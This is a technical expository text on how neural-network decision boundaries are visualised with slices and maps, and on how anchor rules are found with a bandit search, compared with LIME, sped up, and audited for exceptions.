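A photograph has thousands of features, and a curve for a single pixel would usually say little. Researchers instead choose directions that change many pixels together. To draw a flat slice through an image x, they pick two directions u and v, classify the points

x + a·u + b·v

for a grid of values of a and b, and colour each point by its predicted class. Every colour in the drawing is a real prediction. If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, distances on the page are also proportional to L2 distances between the images. The drawing omits every change that is not a combination of u and v.

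What a reader sees depends on the choice of directions. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses the direction in which the network's error rises fastest, averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the image, and a second direction perpendicular to it. The network classifies 1,681 altered images, one for each point on a 41-by-41 grid.

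In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew the plane through three images. The horizontal axis runs from one image to another, and the vertical axis is the part of the direction towards the third image that is perpendicular to the horizontal axis. Every point in the triangle between the images is a weighted blend of the three. The researchers avoided slices far from real images because these had few interesting features. When they shuffled the pixels of three photographs and drew the plane through the results, the regions were large and smooth. They also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly enough gives nearly the same output for almost all images made of random pixels. A wide region far from real images is therefore weak evidence of how stable the prediction for a photograph is.

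The same team used slices to compare networks. They took 500 sets of three images, classified 2,500 points in the plane through each set, and counted how often two networks agreed. Two ResNet-18 networks, trained separately on the same data with a standard procedure, agreed on 83.7% of the points. Such networks classified 95.3% of test images correctly. Two vision transformers, a different kind of network, agreed on 75.1% of the points. So if developers retrained a ResNet-18, about one point in six in such a drawing would change colour.

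### Why a slice can make a region look too wide

For the loan model, the simplest slice is a line through the applicant. If income rises by 2 for every rise of 1 in debt, the score stays at 40, so the bank approves every application on this line. The line runs from an income of 40 with no debt to an income of 100 with a debt of 30, a length of 67. The boundary is only 8.94 away, at right angles to the line, but the slice doesn't show it.

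With many features, a slice at a random angle nearly always has this problem, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the boundary is flat, the nearest boundary point in a random two-dimensional slice is typically about √(n/2) times as far away as the true nearest point, where n is the number of features. This factor is about 39 for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values each, and about 274 for a standard ImageNet photograph.

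Slices through several images may be even worse at showing the nearest boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found that the boundary near CIFAR-10 images was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. They collected 200 directions of strong curvature that many images shared, and noise in these directions changed the predictions of a network called LeNet far more often than other noise of the same size. For LeNet, the component of an adversarial perturbation in the space spanned by these directions had 64% of the perturbation's full length. The figure was 25% for random noise and only 10% for the difference between two images. A plane through three images is built from such differences, so it largely avoids the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

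The opposite choice is to draw the slice along the directions in which the smallest changes alter the class. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for these directions in 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changes its class, then repeatedly for the smallest one perpendicular to all those already found. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random mixtures of these directions. This distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions. In a conventionally trained network, the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, so a typical image has dozens of independent directions in which a barely visible change alters its class.

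The distances Paiton and colleagues found are upper limits, as with any search for adversarial examples. Their averages over random mixtures may also be too low for the full set of mixtures, because they excluded boundary points outside the permitted range of pixel values, and the boundary was probably farther away in the excluded directions than in the rest. This removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for the conventional network and up to 40% for one trained to resist adversarial examples. Even so, a slice along the directions from this search shows nearby boundaries much better than a slice through three photographs.

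### Drawing a slice exactly

A grid of points can miss a thin strip of another class. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, solved this problem for networks made of piecewise-linear units, like the small loan network in the previous section. Such a network divides the input space into pieces and applies a single linear formula within each. SplineCam finds these pieces on a chosen flat slice without sampling:

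1. It draws the lines along which units in the first layer switch on or off, which cut the slice into polygons.
2. Within each polygon the first layer is linear, so the switching lines of the second layer are straight there too. SplineCam adds them and cuts the polygons further.
3. It repeats this for each later layer. In every final polygon, the decision boundary is the straight line, if there is one, where the scores of two classes are equal.

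One unit in the loan network switches on where income equals twice the debt, and the other where income equals 50 plus twice the debt. These two lines divide the rectangle of applications into three pieces. The network's output is 0 in the first piece, equals the loan score in the middle one and is 50 in the last. The output is exactly 20 only in the middle piece, along the boundary where income equals 20 plus twice the debt.

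Larger networks have many more pieces. On the same slice through a space of handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 pieces, and a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. Computing time depends on both depth and the number of pieces. SplineCam found 132,000 pieces in 134 seconds for a network with one very wide layer, but took about seven minutes to find 1,000 for the much deeper VGG16.

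SplineCam's drawing is exact up to rounding errors, but it covers only the slice. When Humayun and colleagues trained a network to tell two breeds of cat apart, the boundary in one of their slices moved out of the drawn area between the 100th and 150th passes through the training data. Later drawings of that slice show a single class, although the network still separates two. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes an efficient extension to slices with more than two dimensions as future research. Networks with smoothly curved units, or with the attention layers used in transformers, are not piecewise linear, so SplineCam cannot draw their regions exactly.

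### Maps of a whole dataset

A flat slice passes through only a few of the images in a dataset. A decision boundary map is meant to show all of them on one page. *ShapDBM* (2026) describes the usual way to build one. An algorithm called a projection places every input in the dataset at a point on a plane. A model called the inverse projection learns to turn points on the plane back into inputs. It then creates an artificial input for each pixel of the map, including pixels where there are no data, and the classifier's prediction for that input determines the pixel's colour. In an example from *UnProjection* (2021), a picture of a handwritten 2 becomes a pair of coordinates, and a neural network turns them back into a picture.

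The reconstruction is only approximate, so a map can show the wrong class even at the location of a real input. Suppose a deliberately crude map of the loan model uses a projection that keeps an applicant's income and discards the debt, and an inverse projection that fills in the average debt of 25. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 is then reconstructed with a debt of 25 and a score of 10. The map therefore places an approved applicant in the rejected zone, and it puts the boundary at an income of 70. It also covers only the line through the rectangle where debt is 25. Similarly, a two-dimensional map of images covers at most a curved surface within the space of all images, because each pixel of the map stands for only one input.

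Distances on a map are also unreliable. Paiton and colleagues, who cite the maps of Rodrigues, Telea and others as an example of this approach, note that projections distort distances and can send different inputs to the same point, so a wide band of colour around an image does not show that the image is far from the boundary. Two checks can help judge a map: measuring how far each input moves when it is projected and reconstructed, and comparing the colour at its location with the classifier's prediction for the original. Both checks test the map only at the data points, and neither gives a way to convert a distance on the map into a robustness radius.

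### Separate patches and connected regions

Slices often show one class in several separate patches. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) drew straight lines between images and recorded a network's output along them. Most lines between images of different classes crossed the boundary once, but some crossed it several times. A class that disappears and returns along a line may still occupy a single region. For example, a straight line across both arms of a horseshoe passes through metal twice, although the horseshoe is one piece.

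Fawzi and colleagues tested whether a path could connect two inputs of the same predicted class without leaving that class. Their algorithm first checks the straight line between the inputs. If part of the line lies in another region, the algorithm takes the midpoint, moves it to the nearest point of the right class if necessary, and repeats the procedure on each half. The team applied it to CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using three kinds of image pairs, 1,000 of each. In the first kind, both images were ordinary photographs. In the second, one was a photograph of something else that the researchers had perturbed until the network assigned it to the desired class. In the third, one was random noise perturbed in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair. In one example, the straight line between two images crossed four other regions, but a slightly bent path stayed inside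 the class.

The regions were connected but not convex, so a blend of images from one region can fall outside it. A random blend of two images from the same class kept that class about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

This result does not rule out isolated pockets like the ones Laugel and colleagues found in their two-feature iris model. A small pocket may contain none of the sampled inputs, and Fawzi and colleagues checked each path only at a finite number of points. A network's design and training also affect the shape of its regions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) discusses theorems showing that sufficiently narrow networks with certain kinds of unit can only have connected regions. Somepalli and colleagues trained networks on data with 20% wrong labels. When the networks had barely enough capacity to fit the data, the slices were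 full of small fragments that differed between training runs. Wider networks trained on the same data had smoother regions. The slices alone do not show whether the fragments join up elsewhere.

A connected region can still have holes. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for them by joining four images of the same predicted class into a loop and trying to fill the loop with a surface that stays in the class. Where part of the surface left the class, their algorithm divided it into smaller patches and moved the corners that were outside the class back across the boundary. It filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers. They also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It detected the hole, by failing to fill the loop, when the hole's radius was at least half a grey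 level per pixel, but it missed holes half that size or smaller. This is strong evidence against large holes around the sampled loops, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

The surfaces usually had to bend. Across the six networks, the simplest surface through the four images passed the test without adjustment for only 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops. A connected region means that one input can change gradually into another of the same class without changing class along the way. The route may require thousands of pixels to change in a coordinated way, and it can run close to the boundary for its whole length.

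## How an anchor rule is found

An anchor is a written rule that describes how much an input can change while nearly always keeping its classification. Unlike a drawing, the rule can include any number of features. For the loan applicant, the rule could be "income is at least 50 and debt is at most 20", because the bank approves nearly all applications that satisfy it.

### The definition

A predicate is a condition on one feature, and a rule is a set of predicates that must all be true. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, start from a perturbation distribution D and restrict it to the changed inputs z that satisfy a rule A. The precision of the rule is the probability that such an input keeps the class of the original input x:

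prec(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) ], where z follows D restricted to A.

A rule is an anchor for x if x satisfies it and its precision is at least a threshold τ, which the researchers set to 0.95. Precision is an average over a distribution of inputs that depends on the rule.

Nobody can calculate the precision exactly for an arbitrary black box, so the working definition allows for sampling error:

Pr[ prec(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

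Here δ is a small probability, 0.05 in the 2018 experiments, that limits the risk of accepting a poor rule because of an unlucky sample. The threshold τ limits how many of the inputs that satisfy the rule can get a different prediction, so even a valid anchor with τ = 0.95 may fail for one in twenty of them.

Many rules can meet this definition. A rule that fixes every feature at its current value always does, because only the original input satisfies it, but it is useless for predicting any other case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore prefer the qualifying rule with the largest coverage, which is the probability that an input drawn from the unrestricted distribution D satisfies the rule.

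The same researchers published an earlier version of the method in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which described the goal as finding "prediction invariance". That version looked for the shortest rule with high precision, because short rules are easier to read and usually apply to more inputs. In one example, a model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If the person had no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicted a lower salary, whatever the other features. The 2018 version made coverage the objective and introduced a more efficient search.

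### Turning features into predicates

For a feature with a few categories, such as marital status, the predicate is the input's own category. Numerical features need cut points. Seldon's *Anchors*, a documentation page for the open-source library Alibi, describes the usual choice, which is quantiles of the training data, such as quartiles or deciles. If the bank cuts income at 50 and debt at 20, the loan applicant, with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, satisfies "income at least 50" and "debt at most 20".

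The cut points limit which rules the search can find. Suppose the bank cut each feature only at its median, which is 50 for income and 25 for debt. The most specific rule the applicant satisfies would then be "income at least 50 and debt at most 25". Its precision is 0.92, so the applicant would have no anchor at the 0.95 threshold. With cuts at the quartiles, the applicant also satisfies "debt at most 12.5". The rule "income at least 50 and debt at most 12.5" has a precision of 1, but only 12.5% of all applications satisfy it.

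When the cut points keep every candidate rule below the precision required for an anchor, Alibi still returns the one with the highest coverage. Users therefore need to check the precision reported with the rule.

### Adding one predicate at a time

With n predicates there are 2ⁿ possible rules, or more than a million for n = 20, so the search builds rules gradually. It starts with the empty rule, which every input satisfies, and tries adding each available predicate. It keeps the most precise result and repeats the procedure until a rule qualifies as an anchor. The loan example has only four possible rules:

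| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| income at least 50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| debt at most 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| income at least 50 and debt at most 20 | 0.975 | 0.20 |

The precision of the empty rule is the approval rate for the whole population, 0.32. Adding the debt predicate raises it to 0.60, and adding the income predicate instead raises it to 0.55, so the search takes the debt predicate. The precision is still far below 0.95, so the search adds the income predicate. The combined rule has a precision of 0.975 and is the applicant's anchor.

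The exceptions lie in a small triangle where income is between 50 and 60 and debt is between 15 and 20. Accepting them makes the rule slightly wider than the joint ranges in the first section, which had no exceptions. The widest of those ranges requires an income of at least 60 and a debt of at most 20. It covers 16% of applications, while the anchor covers 20%.

Adding a predicate can never increase coverage, but it can reduce precision. For example, the applicant also satisfies "income at most 70". Adding this predicate to the anchor would remove only approved applications and keep all the exceptions, which would lower the precision to 0.9375, too low for the rule to remain an anchor.

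Sometimes the empty rule is the anchor. If a bank rejected 97% of all applications, the prediction for any rejected applicant would stay the same in 97% of draws without any conditions. Seldon notes that this can happen with very imbalanced datasets. An empty anchor shows that rejection is stable under the chosen distribution, but it does not identify any feature as the reason.

### Sampling until the best candidate is clear

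The precisions in the table come from simple geometry, but for a real model the search has to estimate them from queries. A fixed number of queries per candidate would be more than needed when one rule is far more precise than the others, and too few when two are close. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat each round as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play without knowing how often each one wins. Each candidate rule is a machine, or "arm". To play it, the algorithm draws one changed input that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The play wins if the class stays the same and loses if it changes, so the arm's probability of winning is the rule's precision.

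The aim is to find the best arm, rather than to maximize the total reward from the draws. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) calls it the fixed-confidence setting when the user decides in advance how much risk of a wrong answer to accept and the algorithm tries to use as few draws as possible.

The anchor search uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which comes from the work of Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It maintains an estimate of each rule's precision, with an upper and a lower confidence bound, and works as follows:

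1. It finds the rule with the highest estimate and, among the others, the rival with the highest upper bound.
2. It draws one more changed input for each of these two rules and updates their bounds.
3. It repeats these steps until the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε.

The chosen rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. The samples go mainly to the rules that are hardest to tell apart. An alternative, racing, samples all the remaining candidates equally and eliminates those that fall behind. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared the two strategies and found strong evidence for directing samples to the rules that are hardest to tell apart.

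The "KL" in the name stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two probabilities apart:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If a share p of n draws keep the class, the confidence bounds are the lowest and highest values of q for which n × d(p, q) is at most some number β. For one check of one bound, β can be ln(1/δ), which is about 3 when δ is 0.05. KL-LUCB needs a larger β because it checks many bounds repeatedly, so it would use more draws than the following figures for the loan show. Those figures also assume that the observed shares equal the true precisions.

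The rules "debt at most 20" and "income at least 50" differ in precision by only 0.05. This is within the tolerance ε of 0.1 used in the 2018 experiments, so KL-LUCB may return either rule. It needs about 260 draws for each rule at this tolerance, and would need about 2,300 for each with no tolerance. The choice doesn't matter here because both rules lead to the same pair of predicates in the next round.

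The algorithm then tests whether the chosen rule is an anchor. It keeps sampling until the rule's lower bound is above τ and it accepts the rule, or the upper bound is below τ and it rejects the rule. The applicant's anchor, with a precision of 0.975, needs about 375 draws to pass. Hoeffding bounds, which the researchers had used in 2016, depend only on the difference between the precision and τ and would need about 2,400. The KL bounds are tighter here because shares close to 1 vary less from sample to sample. The two kinds of bound differ little for probabilities near 0.5. Showing that a precision of 0.60 is above 0.55 takes about 590 draws with a KL bound and 600 with a Hoeffding bound. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about bandit algorithms in general.

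Rules with a precision very close to the threshold take many samples to check. For a rejected applicant with an income of 10, the predicate "income at most 40" has a precision of exactly 0.95, which is the threshold. Further draws would not be expected to push either bound past it, so sampling could continue indefinitely. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in separating two nearly equal candidates. They suggest increasing ε or δ, or limiting the number of samples.

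### Keeping several candidates

A search that keeps only one rule cannot undo a bad choice. Suppose a more complicated loan model had a third predicate that had a precision of 0.65 on its own but added little to the other two. The search would choose it first and then still have to add the other two. The resulting anchor would have three predicates when two would have been enough, so fewer applicants would satisfy it.

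Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the B best rules in each round, with B = 10 in the 2018 experiments. It extends all of them, then chooses the next B using a version of KL-LUCB that selects several rules at once. Among the rules whose lower bound is above τ, the search stores the one with the largest coverage. The search continues after it finds an anchor, because another branch may contain one with larger coverage. It can discard any rule whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor so far, since adding predicates cannot increase a rule's coverage. It stops when no candidates remain.

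Even this search may miss the anchor with the largest coverage. If two predicates are useful only in combination, neither may rank among the ten best on its own, in which case the search never tries them together. The KL-LUCB guarantee covers the selection within each round, not the search as a whole. The researchers did not test how sensitive the results were to B, ε and δ. They report that each explanation in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

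Predictions near a decision boundary can require long rules. In one case from the income data, the model put the probability that a person earned more than $50,000 at only 0.57, and the anchor had to include nine of the twelve features. Hardly anyone else would satisfy such a rule, so it shows little about the model except that almost any change to this input could alter the prediction.

### Perturbing tables, text and images

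The definition of an anchor leaves the perturbation distribution open, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose a different one for each kind of data.

For tabular data, the algorithm tests a rule using real records from a validation set, which the model was not trained on. It keeps the features in the rule within their conditions and takes all the other values together from one randomly chosen record. One dataset came from Lending Club, an online lender, and the model predicted whether a loan would turn out bad, meaning that the borrower would pay late or default. For one loan, the anchor was a FICO score, a common American credit rating, of at most 649. When the algorithm kept the score in that range and replaced the other details with those of other borrowers, the model nearly always predicted a bad loan. For another loan, the model predicted a good outcome, and the anchor required both a score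 from 649 to 699 and a loan amount from $5,400 to $10,000.

For tabular data, the method draws samples from the whole dataset, not from the neighbourhood of the input. The first section's applicant with a debt of 19.9, who would lose the approval if the debt rose by 200, satisfies the same anchor, which again has a precision of 0.975. So a short, precise rule is not evidence that an input is far from the boundary.

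In text, each predicate requires a particular word to be present. The algorithm randomly replaces other words with words of the same part of speech, and is more likely to choose similar ones. For example, a review sentiment classifier predicted "positive" for "This movie is not bad," and the anchor was "not" and "bad". The subject and verb mattered little, but "not" alone was insufficient because "not good" was an anchor for a negative prediction.

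Alibi can also replace words with a marker for an unknown word, or with words that a language model predicts as likely in that position. If each word has a 50% chance of being replaced, about half of the samples satisfy a one-word rule, a quarter a two-word rule and an eighth a three-word rule, so the shortest anchor for a text has the largest coverage.

For images, the algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a photograph that the Inception-V3 network had classified as a beagle, and the anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when those parts appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. The researchers admit that this distribution of images is "quite unrealistic".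 A precision of 0.95 here applies to collages, and could be quite different for photographs that a camera might take.

Anchors can also expose behaviour that users would not expect. A system for answering questions about pictures answered "dog" to the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when the question was about a floor or a toenail.

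### The comparison with LIME

The 2018 experiments compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. LIME fits a linear model to a black-box model's predictions on perturbed copies of an input and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation. The weights show which features matter, but not how far the input can change before the weights no longer apply.

The researchers ran a study with human users and also simulated users who apply one explanation to new cases. The simulations used three tabular datasets: adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000), rcdv (whether a released prisoner is arrested again) and the lending data. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They generated explanations for records in the validation set and applied them to a separate test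 set.

A simulated user with an anchor makes a prediction only when the new case satisfies the rule. For LIME, the researchers simulated a naive user, who applies the linear model to every case, and a tuned user, who applies it only when it gives a probability above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that the average precision matched that of the anchors. In the table, precision is the percentage of the user's predictions that were correct, and coverage is the percentage of test cases for which the user made a prediction.

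| Dataset and model | Coverage, tuned LIME | Coverage, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Precision, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic | 21.6 | 10.7 | 81.0 | 95.6 |
| adult, trees | 20.2 | 9.7 | 81.0 | 96.2 |
| adult, network | 17.3 | 7.6 | 79.6 | 95.6 |
| rcdv, logistic | 17.3 | 6.8 | 76.6 | 95.8 |
| rcdv, trees | 2.6 | 4.8 | 71.7 | 94.8 |
| rcdv, network | 1.5 | 1.1 | 65.7 | 93.4 |
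| lending, logistic | 12.2 | 28.6 | 80.2 | 99.7 |
| lending, trees | 9.1 | 28.4 | 79.9 | 99.3 |
| lending, network | 5.4 | 16.6 | 77.0 | 96.7 |

The precision columns, where anchors look much better, are an uneven comparison. The naive user makes a prediction for every test case, including those unlike the original input, while the user with an anchor makes no prediction for at least 71% of them. Coverage at equal precision is a fairer test. Tuned LIME had the larger coverage in five of the nine settings and anchors in the other four, including all three on the lending data. However, the researchers used the test set to choose LIME's cut-offs, which a real user could not do. The cut-offs ranged from 67% to 91%, so a user could not rely on a single one either.

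The experiment supports the claim that anchors make the limits of an explanation explicit with little loss of coverage. Their average precision met or exceeded the 95% target in all but two settings, where it fell slightly short. The next section covers the causes of such shortfalls. For the loan model, a linear explanation would do better than any anchor, because two weights and a threshold describe every decision exactly.

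A single anchor usually covers few cases. For the neural network on the rcdv data, the average anchor applied to about one test case in 90. To describe more of a model, the researchers built sets of anchors, adding one at a time to cover as many validation records as possible. Ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the rcdv test cases for the tree model, compared with 4.8% for an average single anchor. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues found that two rules were enough to cover 65% of the adult data and 81% of a hospital readmission dataset.

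### Later changes to the search

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) compares the default search with an exhaustive version for text, which evaluates every possible rule. According to the companion paper *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the exhaustive version selects all rules that are precise enough, then the shortest of these, and finally the most precise of the shortest. The default search does not necessarily choose the most precise rule in that last step. Lopardo and colleagues still found that the two gave very similar results in practice, which suggests that the default search's shortcuts do little harm, at least for text.

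*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) tries to reduce the number of queries needed for summaries that combine the anchors of many documents to find the words that matter most to a model. An error in one anchor matters less in such a summary, so the method accepts lower confidence and precision by raising δ and lowering the threshold τ for a word that has often been an anchor before. It also chooses replacement words from 50 suggestions by a language model instead of 500, which saved time without reducing the quality of the summary. A person who wants one reliable anchor would not get the same savings, because they come partly from weakening the anchor's guarantee.

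Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, keep the 0.95 threshold and save time by reusing earlier work. Their program stores each input it has explained, together with an intermediate rule from the search that had reached a precision of about 0.8. Such a rule is still general enough to suit other inputs. When a new input arrives, the program looks for a similar one in its memory. If it finds none, it runs the ordinary search and stores the result. If it finds one, it adapts the stored rule in two steps:

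1. It replaces each feature in the rule with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, the word "best" from one favourable sentence might become "nice" in another. In a picture of a cat, patches showing the ears would replace the ears of the stored cat.
2. It continues the ordinary search from this rule instead of the empty one, adding predicates until the precision is high enough.

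The program therefore skips the early rounds of sampling. Yu and colleagues measured the average time per explanation on several tasks:

| Task | Model | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income | neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income | boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |
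| Film reviews (RT-Polarity) | random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× | 32% |
| Film reviews (RT-Polarity) | Llama 3 8B | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Images | YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× | 47% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Gemma-2-2B | 269.96 s | 59.17 s | 4.56× | 78% |
| News topics | Gemma-2-2B | 259.31 s | 88.96 s | 2.91× | 66% |

The gains were largest for language models, which are slow to query. Yu and colleagues attribute the variation in gains partly to query time, but this cannot explain why the number of samples fell by 87% for Llama and only 32% for the random forest on the same film reviews.

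The faster search produces slightly worse rules. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average anchor grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words, while precision stayed nearly the same. Coverage fell more for Gemma on film reviews, from 0.17 to 0.13. Rules get worse when the stored input is not similar enough to the new one, because the adapted rule then contains words that contribute little and the search has to add others. Users can require closer matches, but the program will then find usable rules less often, at least until it has explained more inputs.

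The measured times also depend on an unusually weak confidence setting. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 and call this the default for anchors, but the 2018 experiments used 0.05. A δ of 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule's precision reaches the threshold. In the simplified loan calculation, the applicant's anchor would pass after about 64 draws instead of 375. Both programs used the same setting, so their comparison is fair, but the speed-up at 95% confidence could be larger or smaller.

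Yu and colleagues also describe work that changes both the search and the kind of rule it finds. Chiu, Le Ny and David combined anchors with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many ways of extending a partial rule and concentrates on the promising ones. Their rules describe sequences of events and are meant for systems whose decisions depend on what happened earlier. Another method, ConLUX, replaces raw features with concepts that people recognise, so a predicate can refer to an idea in a text rather than a single word.

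## When an anchor's promise fails

Ribeiro and colleagues say that anchors describe a model's behaviour in a way that "virtually guarantees correct understanding". But the loan applicant's anchor, "income is at least 50 and debt is at most 20", is easy to misread. If the applicant's income fell from 60 to 52 and the debt rose from 10 to 19, both conditions would still hold, but the score would be only 52 − 2 × 19 = 14 and the bank would reject the application.

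The rule is a valid anchor all the same, because precision is an average over the inputs that satisfy the rule and not a guarantee for each of them. All the exceptions lie in one corner, with incomes from 50 to 60 and debts from 15 to 20. The bank rejects half of the applications in this corner and approves all the others that satisfy the rule. If a share w of the people who satisfy the rule come from the corner, then

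precision = 1 − w/2.

In the original population w is 5%, so the precision is 0.975. If a recession pushes w above 10%, the precision drops below 0.95 and the rule is no longer an anchor. If every new applicant comes from the corner, the precision is 0.5 and the rule predicts no better than a coin toss. The search cannot detect such a shift, because it samples only from the records the bank supplied.

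### Counting the inputs that break a rule

An auditor who can translate a model into logical formulas can check an anchor against the model itself instead of relying on a sample. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this for binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal units' outputs can only be −1 or 1, in the 2019 paper *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. All the features were categories, so the number of possible inputs was finite. They combined the network, the anchor and the set of allowed inputs into one formula, whose solutions are the inputs that satisfy the anchor. The anchor's precision is the share of these inputs that the network assigns to the original class.

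Exact counting was impractical even for networks with about 25 units per layer, so a program called ApproxMC3 estimated the counts. At the chosen settings, it guarantees only that an estimate will be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count in at least four-fifths of cases. But earlier studies had found typical errors of about 4%.

The team computed anchors for 300 random inputs from each of three datasets used in the 2018 experiments, again with a threshold of 0.95. The anchor program's estimates of precision averaged over 0.99. Precision measured by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 on the adult data, 0.25 on the rcdv data about released prisoners and 0.13 on the lending data. For a typical adult anchor, about a third of all possible inputs that satisfied the rule got a different prediction.

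Narodytska and colleagues then counted only inputs that satisfied the anchor and differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features. The average gap fell to 0.20 on the adult data, 0.21 on rcdv and 0.08 on lending. Sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps of this size, because the search accepts a rule only when a lower confidence bound on its precision exceeds the threshold. The gaps probably arise mainly because the anchor search draws values from real records, whereas the counts gave every combination of values equal weight.

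### Searching for a single exception

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested anchors more strictly, using boosted decision trees. They trained models with 50 trees per class, each three levels deep, and computed an anchor for every distinct record in five datasets. Their tool, XPlainer, then searched all possible inputs for one that satisfied the anchor but got a different prediction.

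| Dataset | Records | Anchors with an exception | Average conditions, anchor | Average conditions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| rcdv | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The threshold of 0.95 permits some exceptions, but this test counts a single exception as a failure, so these percentages do not show that the anchors missed their target. The loan applicant's anchor would fail the test too. The test refutes a stronger reading, that an anchor's conditions determine the class regardless of the other features' values. On the lending data, even that reading was right for 97% of anchors, probably because the credit score alone determines many of the predictions. LIME had fewer failures than anchors on four of the five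 datasets, but the researchers had given it the number of features a correct explanation needed.

An exception to an anchor can be an ordinary record. One small animal classifier labeled a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor for that prediction was no hair, no milk, no fins and, according to the dataset, no teeth. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

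XPlainer can also repair such a rule. It starts with all the feature values of the original input and goes through them one at a time, removing each one only if it can prove that the prediction would still hold for every possible input that shares the remaining values. It tries to remove features outside the anchor first, to preserve as much of the anchor as possible. The repaired rule for the pit viper is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It keeps two of the four original conditions and has no exceptions.

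The repaired rules are longer, so fewer inputs satisfy them. On the German credit data, the average rule grew from 2.2 conditions to 9.0. Searching for the shortest correct rule reduced the average to 6.3 but took about a minute per repair instead of eight seconds. XPlainer also needs full access to the model, so it cannot repair anchors for a black box. A later section covers methods that produce provably correct explanations without a repair step.

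### Inputs that never occur

Both audits covered combinations of values that no real person has. A defender of anchors can reply that exceptions among such inputs do not matter. Suppose that no applicant's debt exceeds 30% of their income. Anyone with an income of at least 50 then scores at least 40% of that income, which is at least 20, so the loan anchor has no exceptions among real applicants. Its precision under a uniform count would still be 0.975, and a search for exceptions would still find the income of 52 with a debt of 19.

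In the 2018 simulations, anchors had an average precision of at least 93.4% on real test records, which supports this reply. An anchor can therefore be accurate for the people in a dataset but inaccurate for all possible people.

The toad was a real record, but the samples used to build an anchor are not always realistic. In tabular data, each sample takes all its values outside the rule from one record, so those values fit together but may not fit the rule. For example, if the rule requires a person to be unemployed, the other values may come from a well-paid surgeon's record. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes the perturbation distribution of anchors as closely related to LIME's, so switching from LIME to anchors does not avoid unrealistic samples.

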